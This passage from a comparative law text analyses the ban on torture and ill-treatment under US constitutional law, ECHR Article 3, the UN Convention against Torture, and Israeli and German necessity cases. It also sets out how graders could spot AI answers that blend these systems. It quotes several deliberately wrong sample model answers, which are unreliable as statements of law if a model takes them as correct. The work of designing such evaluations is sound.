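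The same limit excludes police interrogation, because a suspect under questioning has not been convicted of the crime. The Constitution instead protects him mainly through due process, the guarantee that government will not take life, liberty or property without lawful procedure. Judges also read this guarantee as a ban on official conduct that "shocks the conscience".

*Chavez v. Martinez* (2003) concerned an officer in California who questioned Oliverio Martinez in hospital while doctors treated him for police gunshot wounds that left him blind and partly paralysed. The Supreme Court sent his due process claim back to the lower courts. Three justices thought the claim should fail, partly because the police needed his account of the shooting in case he died. Justice Kennedy thought the officer had exploited Martinez's pain to make him talk. The justices did not settle how much the need for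 information should count.

If an officer beats a man, the rule that an American court applies therefore depends on when he does it:

| Time of the beating | Source of the US rule | Question for the court |
|---|---|---|
| During arrest | Fourth Amendment | Was the force objectively unreasonable? |
| During questioning | Due process | Did the conduct shock the conscience? |
| In jail, awaiting trial | Due process | Was the force objectively unreasonable? |
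| In prison, after conviction | Eighth Amendment | Did the officer act maliciously and sadistically? |

Article 3 applies at all four times. In *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that police violated it by slapping two young men during questioning. The court reasoned that officers diminish a person's dignity, and in principle breach Article 3, when they use force that the person's own conduct has not made strictly necessary.

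### The Article 3 threshold

The standard account of the threshold comes from *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1978. In 1971, the authorities in Northern Ireland used what became known as the five techniques on fourteen detainees to obtain confessions and information about others. They forced the men to stand against a wall for hours in a painful position, hooded them, played continuous loud noise, and deprived them of sleep and of food and drink.

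The judges held that ill-treatment must reach a minimum level of severity before Article 3 applies, and that this minimum is relative. It depends on the circumstances, such as how long the treatment lasts, what it does to the victim's body and mind, and sometimes the victim's sex, age and health. They then held that the ban is absolute, whatever the victim has done.

The Strasbourg judges found that the five techniques were inhuman and degrading but not torture, because the suffering was not intense or cruel enough. Article 3 prohibits inhuman and degrading treatment as well as torture, so the United Kingdom was still in breach. At Ballykinler, an army camp, the authorities had made detainees perform painful exercises. A local court had found the treatment illegal and awarded one man £300. The Strasbourg judges called the practice "discreditable and reprehensible", but found no breach of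 Article 3.

The line between torture and inhuman treatment has moved since 1978. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed only as inhuman and degrading could count as torture in future. In 2018 the Court refused to revise its judgment about the five techniques, but the request concerned newly disclosed evidence about the original case. A model's answer that "the five techniques were not torture" is correct about the 1978 holding, but the Court might classify them differently today.

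A school case shows how Article 3's severity threshold differs from the American limit on scope. In *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), a headmaster hit a seven-year-old three times on the buttocks with a gym shoe. The boy lost under Article 3 by five votes to four because the punishment was not severe enough. A more severe beating would probably have changed the result. Ingraham lost because the Eighth Amendment does not cover schoolchildren, so the severity of his beating did not matter.

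### Does judging severity bring balancing back?

If judges decide how severe is too severe, they might set the threshold higher when the state has a good reason. The right would then be qualified in practice, even if they called the ban absolute.

The factors in *Ireland* give a partial answer, because they cover the treatment and its effect on the victim but not its benefit to anyone else. The police wanted information about a violent campaign that was killing people, but this did not make the five techniques any less inhuman. The Court was more explicit in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), about a terrorism suspect whom Italy wanted to deport to Tunisia. It rejected the argument of the British government, which had intervened in the case, that judges should weigh the risk of torture in Tunisia against the danger the suspect posed in Italy.

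The state's purpose does matter in some cases, though. Surgery can be permissible even when it causes as much pain as torture, and so can imprisonment, which always involves some suffering and humiliation. An officer may also use force to stop one prisoner from stabbing another, but only as much as the attacker's own conduct makes strictly necessary. A greater benefit to the public does not widen any of these allowances. Once the attacker is in handcuffs, beating him is a breach even if it might reveal where he hid another knife.

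The objection is harder to answer for deportation. In *N. v. United Kingdom* (2008), the judges let the government return a woman with HIV to Uganda and referred to a "fair balance" between her rights and the community's interests. Governments have since pressed for more discretion over migration. Strasbourg Observers (2026) describe a March draft of a political declaration that affirmed that Article 3 permits no exceptions and "no legitimate interference", but also addressed its severity threshold. The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted the declaration in May.

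According to Euronews (2026), the adopted text keeps the ban absolute and calls the assessment of minimum severity relative, which matches *Ireland*. Millet News' *Rights groups warn Europe migration declaration could weaken protections* quotes a more contentious passage, under which the threshold should stay "high and constant" and avoid "unnecessary constraints" on decisions to extradite or expel foreigners. A declaration cannot amend the Convention, but if judges raised the threshold to make deportation easier, the state's interests would help decide what counts as inhuman, and the objection would be correct.

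A grader should therefore not mark an answer as blended just because it calls Article 3 both "absolute" and "relative". The answer is wrong if it treats the value of the information, or the danger the person poses, as a reason to permit treatment that would otherwise breach the ban.

### One murderer under two systems

Suppose a 40-year-old man has served a sentence for one murder and then commits another. In Michigan, a judge must sentence an adult his age to life in prison without parole for first-degree murder.

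His Eighth Amendment challenge would fail under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991). Ronald Harmelin received the same mandatory sentence for possessing 672 grams of cocaine, and lost by five votes to four. The majority disagreed about why the length of his sentence was lawful. Justice Scalia and Chief Justice Rehnquist thought the Eighth Amendment does not guarantee proportionate sentences. Justice Kennedy and two colleagues found a narrow guarantee that forbids only extreme sentences that are "grossly disproportionate to the crime". Later decisions treat Kennedy's opinion as controlling.

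Under Kennedy's approach, a judge first compares the gravity of the crime with the severity of the sentence. If this suggests gross disproportion, the judge then compares sentences for other crimes in the state and for the same crime elsewhere, but few prisoners' cases reach this second step. In *Rummel v. Estelle* (1980), the Court upheld a life sentence with the possibility of parole for a man whose three frauds brought him about $229. In *Solem v. Helm* (1983), it struck down a sentence of life without parole for a repeat offender who had written a bad cheque.

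Murder is more serious than possessing cocaine, so the Michigan murderer's claim would fail at the opening comparison. He also could not successfully challenge the sentence for being mandatory, because all five justices in the *Harmelin* majority agreed that the duty to consider mitigating circumstances applies to death sentences and not to prison terms. The Eighth Amendment does not entitle him to a review at 70 either, however much he has changed.

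Michigan's own constitution forbids "cruel *or* unusual" punishment, and in *People v. Bullock* (1992) the state's highest court used it to strike down the same drug penalty that *Harmelin* had upheld. The court has also barred mandatory life without parole for murderers aged 18 to 20. A test question about punishment in Michigan should therefore specify which constitution applies.

If the man had committed his second murder in England, a judge could have made a whole life order, which sets no minimum term after which he could seek parole. Douglas Vinter received such an order in similar circumstances, for killing his wife after his release from a sentence for an earlier murder. He and two other prisoners complained under Article 3.

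In *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Grand Chamber, the Court's most senior panel, found a violation of Article 3 by sixteen votes to one. It accepted that a grossly disproportionate sentence would breach the article, though only on "rare and unique occasions". The prisoners did not argue that their sentences were grossly disproportionate, and the Court ruled for them because the sentences were irreducible. A life sentence must offer some prospect of release and a review of whether detention still serves a legitimate purpose, such as punishment or public protection.

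The judges reasoned that the importance of these purposes can change over decades. A prisoner with no possibility of review can never atone, whatever progress he makes, and his punishment grows longer the longer he lives. He is also entitled to know from the start what he must do to be considered for release. English law let a minister release prisoners, but the published policy limited this to the terminally ill or physically incapacitated, and the judges doubted that letting someone die at home counted as release.

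Under *Vinter*, a state may keep a dangerous prisoner until he dies, provided that it reviews his case. The judges found strong international support for a review within 25 years, but left its form and timing to states within their margin of appreciation. An answer about Article 3 can therefore properly mention the margin of appreciation, even though it never allows a state to torture.

England still has whole life orders, but their status under *Vinter* has changed. The English Court of Appeal clarified in 2014 that the minister must use the release power in line with Article 3, and the Grand Chamber accepted the system in *Hutchinson v. United Kingdom* (2017). An answer that all English whole life orders breach the Convention is therefore out of date. Disputes about irreducible sentences continue elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights' list of recent cases, *Article 3* (2026), includes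 a September 2026 case about an Italian life sentence for prisoners with mafia-related convictions.

The Michigan prisoner and the English prisoner may both die in prison, and both sentences are lawful when imposed. But only the English prisoner has a right to a review that could take account of his rehabilitation.

### How a model might merge the rules

A model asked about police questioning in Ohio might produce this:

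> "The Eighth Amendment prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in custody, and it allows no exceptions. Detectives who kept a suspect awake for three nights to find a hidden gun therefore violated it."

The amendment is American, but the scope and the wording come from Article 3. An American court would probably also condemn the detectives' conduct, but under due process, so the outcome would not reveal the mistake. A case closer to *Chavez*, in which officers urgently need information, is more likely to reveal it. The mistake may also have American causes. People in the United States often call harsh interrogation "cruel and unusual", and the US reservation to the Convention against Torture lists the Eighth Amendment alongside the due process clauses. The words "inhuman or degrading" by themselves are therefore weak evidence of European influence.

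Merging the rules in the other direction could remove protection from a European suspect:

> "Article 3 forbids officers to use force maliciously and sadistically. These officers hurt the suspect in a good-faith effort to find a kidnapped child, so they did not breach it."

The test here comes from *Hudson v. McMillian* (1992), and it turns Article 3's absolute ban into a question about motive. An interrogator who sincerely wants to save a child will usually pass. Yet the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 3 in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), where police had only threatened a kidnapper with pain to make him reveal where the child was.

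The two systems' shared language about sentencing makes another error likely:

> "Article 3 forbids grossly disproportionate sentences. This man has murdered twice, so imprisonment until death is proportionate to his crimes, and he has no right to a review."

The opening sentence is correct, which makes the answer persuasive. But the rest follows *Harmelin* in treating the gravity of the crime as enough to justify the sentence and omitting the requirement of review. A researcher would still have to rule out a European source, because a lower chamber found no violation in *Vinter* in 2012, before the Grand Chamber reversed the result. The lower chamber, however, accepted that an Article 3 problem could arise later if detention stopped serving any legitimate purpose, so an answer that rules out review at any time is closer to the American rule.

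A model could also make the opposite error and give the Michigan murderer a constitutional right to seek release, drawing on either *Vinter* or *Graham*. In *Graham*, the US Supreme Court required states to give juveniles who had not killed a "meaningful opportunity to obtain release". If the answer mentions maturity, the model has probably applied this American rule for juveniles to an adult. If it mentions a review after 25 years, that suggests the model drew on Strasbourg case law.

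Treating Article 3 as a proportionality test is most harmful when a model applies the test to how prisoners are treated as well as to their sentences. On that reading, guards could treat a prisoner more harshly the worse his crime had been. A researcher could test for this error by describing the same beating several times and changing only the prisoner's conviction, from shoplifting to mass murder. The model should give the same answer each time about whether the beating violates Article 3.

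## The Convention against Torture and national necessity defences

The European ban on torture has a worldwide counterpart, the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), in force since 1987. Most countries have joined it, including the United States, Israel, Germany and Canada. It is much longer than Article 3 of the European Convention because it defines torture, lists what states must do to prevent and punish it, and sets up a committee of experts. The UN Convention also has an Article 3, which deals with deportation, so a model that outputs "Article 3 forbids this" has not identified a rule unless it also names the convention.

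### What the UN Convention forbids

Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone inflicts intentionally, either for a purpose such as obtaining information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for a reason based on discrimination. The definition also requires that a public official inflict the pain, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. A kidnapper who burns his victim is therefore not a torturer under Article 1 unless an official was involved. A prison doctor who causes severe pain by mistake is not a torturer either, because the pain was not intentional. Pain that comes only from lawful sanctions does not count as torture.

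Article 2(2) of the Convention rules out every justification based on exceptional circumstances, including war, the threat of war and political instability. Article 2(3) rules out orders from a superior as a justification. Article 4 requires states to make torture a crime, with penalties that reflect its gravity. Under Article 15, a court may not use a statement as evidence if it is established to have resulted from torture, except in a case against the alleged torturer, to prove that the statement was made.

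Article 16 of the Convention against Torture covers cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture, perhaps because the pain was not severe enough. States must prevent such treatment, and the article extends to it "in particular" the duties to train officials, review interrogation methods, investigate abuse and hear complaints. It does not list the rule that exceptional circumstances never justify torture, the ban on deporting people to countries where they risk torture, or the exclusion of evidence obtained by torture. A government could argue from this omission that an emergency may justify ill-treatment short of torture. The European Convention on Human Rights rules out that argument because its Article 3 puts torture and inhuman treatment under the same ban.

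The UN Committee against Torture, the ten independent experts who supervise the treaty, rejects the argument. Its *General comment No. 2* (2007) treats the ban on ill-treatment, like the ban on torture, as non-derogable, meaning that states cannot suspend it in an emergency, and applies Articles 3 to 15 to both. This is the Committee's interpretation, and the wording of Article 16 is less clear.

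### How much the Committee's views bind

The Committee reviews each state's periodic reports and publishes criticisms called concluding observations. It also issues general comments, which explain how it reads the treaty. It can hear complaints from individuals under Article 22, but only against states that have declared that they accept this procedure. Germany and Canada have made this declaration, but the United States and Israel have not.

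In December 2001, Sweden expelled Ahmed Agiza, an Egyptian asylum seeker, after Egypt promised to treat him humanely. Ruling on his complaint in *Agiza v. Sweden* (2005), the Committee found that Sweden had breached Article 3 of the UN Convention, both because it should have known that Egypt commonly tortured detainees like him and because the promise came with no way to enforce it.

Article 22 calls the result of such a complaint the Committee's "views", and nothing in the treaty makes them binding as a judgment is. In a passage of the general comment that the Atlas of Torture reproduces, the Committee nevertheless holds that states must keep improving their laws in accordance with its concluding observations and views. Courts have differed on how far to accept this kind of claim, and the leading decisions concern other UN committees.

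In *Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, considered whether Congo had violated a human rights treaty by detaining and expelling a Guinean businessman. It held that it should give "great weight" to the supervising committee's interpretation of the treaty but did not have to follow it. In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), Qatar complained of racial discrimination after the Emirates ordered Qataris to leave the country. The committee supervising the treaty against racial discrimination thought that treating people differently because of their current nationality could fall under the treaty. The ICJ considered this view but disagreed after applying the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties.

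The Spanish Supreme Court went much further in July 2018. Ángela González Carreño had repeatedly reported her former husband's violence, but the courts allowed him unsupervised visits with their daughter, and he killed her during one in 2003. The UN committee on discrimination against women found in 2014 that Spain had violated González Carreño's rights. When Spain did nothing, she sued, and the Supreme Court held that the committee's views bound Spain and awarded her €600,000. The court relied partly on the Spanish constitution, which makes ratified treaties part of national law, so the judgment is not evidence that such views bind courts in Germany or Canada.

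A model could easily blend the UN and European systems. Article 46 of the European Convention requires states to obey final judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in cases against them, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers supervises their compliance. An answer that Sweden "was legally bound to execute the Committee's judgment in *Agiza*" would give the UN Committee's views the force of a European Court judgment. The opposite answer, that the views are only opinions a court may ignore, is hard to reconcile with *Diallo*.

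The Convention itself binds every state that has joined it, so the ban on torture is certain despite the uncertainty about the Committee's views. The ICJ held in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012) that the ban is also a peremptory norm, a rule of international law that states cannot set aside by agreement. The Committee had already taken this position in its general comment.

### The American version of the treaty

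The United States ratified the UN Convention in 1994 on conditions that the Senate had set in 1990. The most important is a reservation, which lets a state change or exclude the effect of part of a treaty for itself. Under this reservation, Article 16, which covers "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment", binds the United States only to the extent that the Fifth, Eighth or Fourteenth Amendment already prohibits such treatment or punishment.

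If a user asks whether a guard in an Ohio prison breached the United States' obligations under Article 16 by punching a convicted inmate, a correct answer has to address whether the guard acted maliciously and sadistically, which is the Eighth Amendment test. If the victim was a suspect under interrogation, the answer should apply due process instead. A grader who had learned to treat US constitutional law as foreign to treaty law would mark both answers wrong, even though the US reservation makes constitutional law part of the treaty obligation. The same answer about a German prison would be a blend, because Germany made no such reservation.

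The reservation covers only Article 16, so the Eighth Amendment does not define torture. But the United States also attached understandings, which state how it reads other provisions. One requires that the torturer "specifically" intend severe pain. It also limits mental suffering to prolonged harm from certain causes, such as threats of death or severe physical pain, so a threat that badly frightens someone for ten minutes might not qualify. Article 3 forbids deporting a person where there are "substantial grounds" for believing that they would be in danger of torture. In another understanding, the United States reads this to mean that torture is more likely than not.

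The United States also declared that Articles 1 to 16 are not self-executing, so a prisoner cannot sue under them in an American court unless Congress has passed a law giving them effect. Congress has passed several, including a criminal statute on torture abroad and a 2005 law on the treatment of detainees, which repeats the reservation's definition.

Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden objected to the American reservation on Article 16, and the Committee has asked the United States to withdraw it. An answer could include these objections and still give the American position correctly, but it should not present Article 16 without the reservation as the rule an American court would apply.

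### Permission beforehand and a defence afterwards

A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard can plead necessity in most countries if she is prosecuted. The judge looks back at the danger she faced and decides whether to convict. But this defence does not give the local rescue service power to issue rules on when its staff may break into cabins. Lawyers also distinguish necessity as a justification, which means the hiker did nothing unlawful, from necessity as an excuse, which means breaking in was unlawful but she is not to blame.

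Israel's government once argued that necessity could authorise physical interrogation methods in advance. Its General Security Service, now the Israel Security Agency or Shin Bet, interrogated suspects under directives that allowed "moderate physical pressure" to save lives. Interrogators shook suspects violently, and at least one man died after being shaken. They also used the "Shabach" position, tying a suspect to a low chair that tilted forward, with a sack over his head and loud music playing. The government reasoned that if necessity meant that such an act was not a crime, superiors could tell interrogators beforehand when to do it.

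In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), often cited as HCJ 5100/94, nine justices of the Israeli Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. President Barak wrote that a lawful interrogation is free of torture and of cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and that these prohibitions are "absolute", with no exceptions and no balancing. The necessity defence concerns one person's improvised reaction to an unpredictable event, so it cannot support general directives. Giving interrogators the power to use physical means would require a statute from Israel's parliament, and the justices took no position on whether it should pass one.

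The justices still allowed an interrogator tried for using physical means to plead necessity if the conditions were met. They were prepared to assume that the defence covered a "ticking bomb" set to explode in days or even weeks, because the law requires the act to be immediately necessary but not the danger to be immediate. They also allowed the Attorney General to draw up guidelines for his own decisions about whom to prosecute.

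Barak's judgment therefore contains an absolute ban and a possible defence for someone who breaks it. The two are consistent if the ban governs what the state may do and the defence governs whether an individual official goes to prison, but less so if every official who uses force in an emergency can expect the defence to succeed. Barak also never decided whether the methods were torture. He compared them with the five techniques in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights had found did not amount to torture.

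A model trained on Cardozo Law School's online English translation of the judgment would also be trained on a serious error in its abstract. According to the abstract, the justices held that the necessity defence "could serve to ex ante allow" the methods, and the outcome was "Petition denied". In the judgment itself, the court held that necessity cannot serve as a basis of authority, and it granted the order that the petitioners wanted. A model that repeated the abstract would misstate Israeli law without having merged it with another country's law.

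### From ticking bombs to hidden rifles

The next important case began in 2012, when Israeli interrogators suspected that Firas Tbeish, a detained Hamas member, knew where a weapons cache was. They used what the government calls "special means" on him on two days that September. He said they punched him until he lost a tooth, bent him backwards over a chair and shook him unconscious. The interrogators denied most of this. His medical records listed a swollen jaw and a painful knee, and an official inspector accepted that he had vomited once. The authorities closed his complaint without a criminal investigation.

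In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), three justices of the Israeli Supreme Court upheld that decision. Justice Elron began with the definition in Article 1 of the UN Convention and found that Tbeish had not proved torture. He gave weight to the gaps in Tbeish's account and to his refusal to take a polygraph. The government described the special means to the justices in a closed hearing without Tbeish's lawyers, so the published judgment does not reveal what the interrogators did.

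Elron then turned to the necessity defence in section 34K of the Penal Law, which some English texts number 34(11). He drew five conditions from it: the act must be immediately necessary, the danger must be real, the threatened injury must be severe, there must be no alternative, and the act must be proportionate to the harm it aims to prevent. He found all five satisfied, although nobody knew when an attack with the weapons would take place. Justice Amit admitted that this was not a classic ticking bomb case.

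*Tbeish* also widened the practical role of the defence. The justices accepted internal guidelines under which an interrogator can consult superiors during an interrogation about whether to use special means. Tbeish's lawyers had argued that a decision made by committee under written procedures is no longer an improvised reaction, but the justices considered the consultation to be advice about one case, which the 1999 judgment allowed, rather than the general permission it forbade. Elron added in passing that some theorists treat necessity as a justification, which would remove the act from the criminal prohibition. That view is hard to reconcile with Barak's statement that the defence has no "additional normative value" beyond sparing the individual from liability.

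Together, the two judgments support a fairly narrow statement of Israeli law. No official has general authority to use force in interrogations, but one who uses physical means to save lives may escape conviction, and the Attorney General may decide not to prosecute. *Tbeish* does not establish that necessity protects an interrogator who has committed torture, because Elron had already found that there was no torture.

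### What the Committee objects to

The UN Committee against Torture regards even the narrow version of the necessity defence as incompatible with the treaty. Its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of Israel* (2016) explain that the Penal Law does not exclude torture from the defence, so an interrogator could still invoke necessity afterwards and avoid accountability. The Committee asked Israel to "completely remove necessity as a possible justification for torture". Earlier observations in the Atlas of Torture had raised the issue despite Israel's assurances about the 1999 judgment.

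Israel might reply that Article 2(2) restricts what can justify torture but does not mention excuses for an individual. The wording gives this reply some support, but a state that regularly excuses torturers will struggle to show that it punishes torture with appropriate penalties, as Article 4 requires.

The UN's expert on torture, Nils Melzer, made a different criticism of the defence in February 2018, after an Israeli ruling on a similar complaint by Abu Ghosh. In a statement reprinted by Scoop (2018), he called it "completely irrelevant" whether the interrogation had produced useful intelligence. Nine months later, in *Tbeish*, Elron still cited the weapons that the interrogators had found.

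The lesser category of ill-treatment came up when Israel appeared before the Committee in November 2025. UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee against Torture Commend Israel’s Initiative* (2025) reports that Peter Vedel Kessing, one of the experts, asked whether he was right that interrogators could be prosecuted for torture but were immune for cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment if there was a real threat to human life. If he was, an interrogator's immunity under Israeli law can depend on the distinction between torture and lesser ill-treatment, which the Committee considers irrelevant to justification.

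The same review also dealt with much wider allegations. Free Malaysia Today's *UN watchdog urges Israel to probe Gaza ‘torture’ claims* (2025) says that the Committee was deeply concerned about reports of a de facto state policy of organised and widespread torture, and that Israel's ambassador dismissed the allegations as "disinformation". A model should keep these factual disputes separate from the question of what Israeli law permits.

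Complaint figures give some idea of how the defence works in practice. Sharon's *Shin Bet accused of torturing Palestinians to extract confessions; Israel rejects report* describes a study by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, the organisation that brought both cases. Of 1,680 complaints about interrogations between 2001 and 2024, five led to a recommendation for a criminal investigation and none to an indictment. The Justice Ministry rejects the study's claims and says it examines every complaint thoroughly. According to UA.News' *Rights group*, which relays a Jerusalem Post report, the ministry's inspectors acknowledged special methods in 11 of the 37 complaints they decided between 2016 and 2026. Each time, they concluded that the methods were justified and were not torture, following the same order of reasoning as *Tbeish*.

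The study is also relevant to Article 15 because it alleges that torture or other unlawful methods produced detainees' confessions in 33 of the 42 cases it examined. The organisation chose cases in which it had filed complaints and does not claim they are representative.

### A German police chief on trial

Germany faced the question after Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, kidnapped and killed eleven-year-old Jakob von Metzler in Frankfurt in September 2002. The police arrested Gäfgen after he collected the ransom, and they believed the boy might still be alive. Wolfgang Daschner, the city's deputy police chief, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain, and to inflict it if he stayed silent. Gäfgen revealed where the boy was within about ten minutes, before anyone had carried out the threat. Daschner recorded his order in the police file.

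In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court found the officer guilty of coercion and Daschner guilty of instructing him to commit it. The court rejected necessity as a defence. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that averts a danger if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed and the act is an appropriate means. The judges held that the police had not exhausted other options, and that a threat of torture can never be an appropriate means because it violates human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution protects absolutely. Section 35 excuses an unlawful act only when the danger threatens the actor, a relative or someone close to him, and the boy was a stranger to both policemen.

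But the judges sympathised with the motive. They cautioned both men and imposed fines that neither had to pay unless he offended again. Daschner's fine was €10,800.

Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence for the murder, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the Grand Chamber classed the threat as inhuman treatment and not torture. It held that Article 3 of the European Convention bans such treatment even when someone's life is at risk. Germany had acknowledged the breach, but the Grand Chamber considered the fines almost token and too lenient to deter other officers. It therefore found, by eleven votes to six, that Germany had violated Article 3.

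Gäfgen lost his other argument, that his murder trial had been unfair. The trial court had excluded what he told the police under threat but admitted physical evidence that this led them to, including the body. The Strasbourg judges held that this evidence had not affected the verdict, because he had confessed again at trial. A model that summarised the case as "Gäfgen won, so the evidence was inadmissible" would be applying the Article 3 result to the separate question of whether his trial was fair.

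### Sending someone to be tortured

States can also expose people to torture by deporting them. In *Suresh v. Canada* (2002), Canada's highest court heard the case of Manickavasagam Suresh, a Sri Lankan refugee whom the Canadian government accused of raising funds for the Tamil Tigers. He said that Sri Lanka would torture him. The court held that deporting someone to a substantial risk of torture will generally violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, but it did not exclude the possibility that exceptional circumstances might justify such a deportation. European judges had already ruled out that exception. The court sent the case back because the minister had not given Suresh a fair procedure.

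The same judgment acknowledged that international law rejects deportation to torture even when national security is at stake, but the judges declined to read that rule into the constitution without qualification. The Committee against Torture criticised this refusal in 2005. By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights refused in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008) to weigh security against the risk of torture, and it rejected a British proposal to require stronger evidence of that risk when the person is dangerous.

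| Rule | Harm that bars removal | Degree of risk | Exception for dangerous people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention, Article 3 | Torture | Substantial grounds for believing in a danger | None |
| The same article, as the United States reads it | Torture | More likely than not | None |
| European Convention, Article 3 | Torture, or inhuman or degrading treatment | Substantial grounds for believing in a real risk | None |
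| Canadian Charter, under *Suresh* | Torture | Substantial risk | Left open for exceptional circumstances |

A blended answer might be that Italy may deport a suspect "in exceptional circumstances", or that Canada may not deport anyone who risks degrading treatment because "Article 3" forbids it. Questions about Canada need particular care because whether it may deport a suspect has one answer under the treaty and a less certain one under the constitution.

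### One kidnapping under four sets of rules

Suppose the police arrest a man as he collects the ransom for a nine-year-old girl. He admits that she is locked in a cellar without water but refuses to give the address. After an hour of questions, an officer twists the man's broken wrist until he says where she is, and the police find her alive.

| Law | Could a superior authorise this in advance? | Does necessity protect the officer? | Was the treatment lawful? |
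|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | No, without a statute | Possibly, if he meets the five conditions | No, under the 1999 judgment |
| Germany | No | No, though his motive may reduce the sentence | No |
| European Convention | No | Cannot excuse the state, which must punish him adequately | No, a breach of Article 3 |
| UN Convention | No | No, if this was torture, on the Committee's reading | No, a breach of Article 2 or Article 16 |

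In Israel, the same limits on interrogation apply to police officers and the security service. The officer would probably have the most trouble meeting the condition that he had no alternative, since he had tried questions for only an hour. Twisting a broken wrist may also well cause severe pain. If it did, all the elements of Article 1 would be present, because he did it intentionally, as an official, to obtain information. *Tbeish* would then help him less, because the justices applied the defence to conduct they had not found to be torture.

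A German court would convict him of causing bodily harm in office, which is more serious than Daschner's threat. The girl's father might have an argument under section 35 if he had done the same thing, but the officer would not. If the court imposed another token fine, Germany would risk losing a second time at the European Court of Human Rights.

Only the two national legal systems decide whether this officer is guilty of a crime. The two treaties bind the state, and the bodies that supervise them examine whether the state prevented, investigated and punished the treatment. An Israeli acquittal would therefore not contradict a finding that Israel had breached the UN Convention, and might be one of the reasons for that finding. The kidnapper could complain to the Committee if this happened in Frankfurt but not if it happened in Tel Aviv, because Israel has not accepted the individual complaints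 procedure in Article 22.

The prosecutor would also want to use the man's statement. Article 15 of the UN Convention excludes the statement if it resulted from torture, but does not mention the fingerprints that the statement led police to find in the cellar. Under *Gäfgen*, using the statement would make the trial unfair whether the treatment was torture or inhuman treatment short of torture. Using the fingerprints would automatically make the trial unfair only if the treatment was torture. Otherwise, the judges would ask whether the fingerprints affected the verdict.

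### "Absolutely prohibited except where necessary"

A model might answer all of this with one sentence:

> "Torture is absolutely prohibited except where necessary to save life, so the officer acted lawfully."

The sentence contradicts itself, since a prohibition with an exception for necessity is not absolute. Its first part matches the UN Convention and Barak's account of Israel's treaty obligations. The exception resembles section 34K, but in Israeli law necessity can stop a court from convicting an individual, while in the model's answer it limits the ban itself. That makes the officer's conduct lawful, which would allow his superiors to order it and to write guidelines for future cases. The answer also omits most of the defence's conditions and applies it to torture, which neither Israeli judgment did.

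For a question about Germany, the answer is wrong on every point that mattered in Daschner's trial. For a question about the UN Convention it contradicts Article 2(2). Israel is harder. Justice Mintz, agreeing with the result in *Tbeish*, referred to "the rule that torture is prohibited, apart from extremely exceptional cases". A model asked about Israeli law could have taken the sentence almost directly from him. It would still be a poor summary of what the Israeli judges decided, but it would not be evidence that the model had merged Israeli law with a treaty. (Whether a model should follow a permissive national rule at all is a separate question.)

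Other sources could also produce it. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Department of Justice advised that necessity might provide a defence for interrogators under the American torture statute. The department withdrew the memorandum in 2004, but commentators have quoted and attacked it ever since. European case law uses similar words with a different meaning in the "necessary in a democratic society" test of Articles 8 to 11 and the "strictly necessary" force that Article 3 permits. A model that extended either phrase to interrogation would be confusing two European rules within the same jurisdiction.

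A researcher could get closer to the cause by separating the questions that the sentence combines. She could ask whether a minister may issue a guideline on painful interrogation before any kidnapping has occurred, whether an officer who acted without one can avoid conviction, and whether the state has complied with the UN Convention. A model that had learned Israeli law correctly would answer "no" to the first, "possibly" to the second, and "no" to the third if the treatment was torture. A model that had turned the defence into an exception would probably answer "yes" to all three.

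The researcher should also look for the reverse error. A model that has learned Article 2(2) thoroughly might output that an Israeli court must refuse to hear a plea of necessity because the ban on torture is absolute. The Committee wants Israel to change its law to make this true. Until Israel does, a defence lawyer who relied on the answer would fail to raise an argument her client is entitled to make.

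## When combining legal systems is legitimate, and which rule counts as right

Courts often use law from other countries, so an answer that draws on several legal systems is not necessarily a blend. It may be authorised borrowing, which is the use of foreign or international law that the governing jurisdiction's own law requires or permits. The permission may come from a constitution, a statute or earlier court decisions. To tell borrowing from blending, a grader has to check whether the governing law permits the particular borrowing and how much weight it gives the borrowed source. An answer that gives a permitted source too much weight still combines the two systems in a way the governing law does not. An answer can also be wrong because it omits a source that the court must consider.

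### Four permissions to borrow

Under section 2 of the UK's *Human Rights Act 1998*, a court deciding a question about a Convention right "must take into account" any relevant judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. *What's in the Human Rights Act?*, a guide from the British Institute of Human Rights, explains that this does not oblige British courts to follow those judgments. They usually do, but in *R v Horncastle* (2009) the UK Supreme Court declined to apply a European Court ruling against convictions that rest mainly on the statement of an absent witness, because it thought the European judges had misunderstood English safeguards. The European Court's Grand Chamber relaxed the rule two years later.

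The permission in section 2 covers Strasbourg's decisions about Convention rights, but it does not let a British judge grant the government a margin of appreciation. Parliament can also withdraw the permission. The Safety of Rwanda Act did so in April 2024 for cases under that Act, so for a time the correct answer about British law depended on whether the Act applied.

South Africa's constitution gives judges more detailed instructions. Under section 39(1), a court interpreting the Bill of Rights "must consider international law" and "may consider foreign law" (*Constitution of the Republic of South Africa*, on the website of ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre). Section 233 goes further for ordinary legislation, requiring courts to prefer any reasonable interpretation that is consistent with international law over one that is not. The legal scholar Carey Miller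 observes that South Africa's late start on human rights gave its judges a useful choice of foreign precedents.

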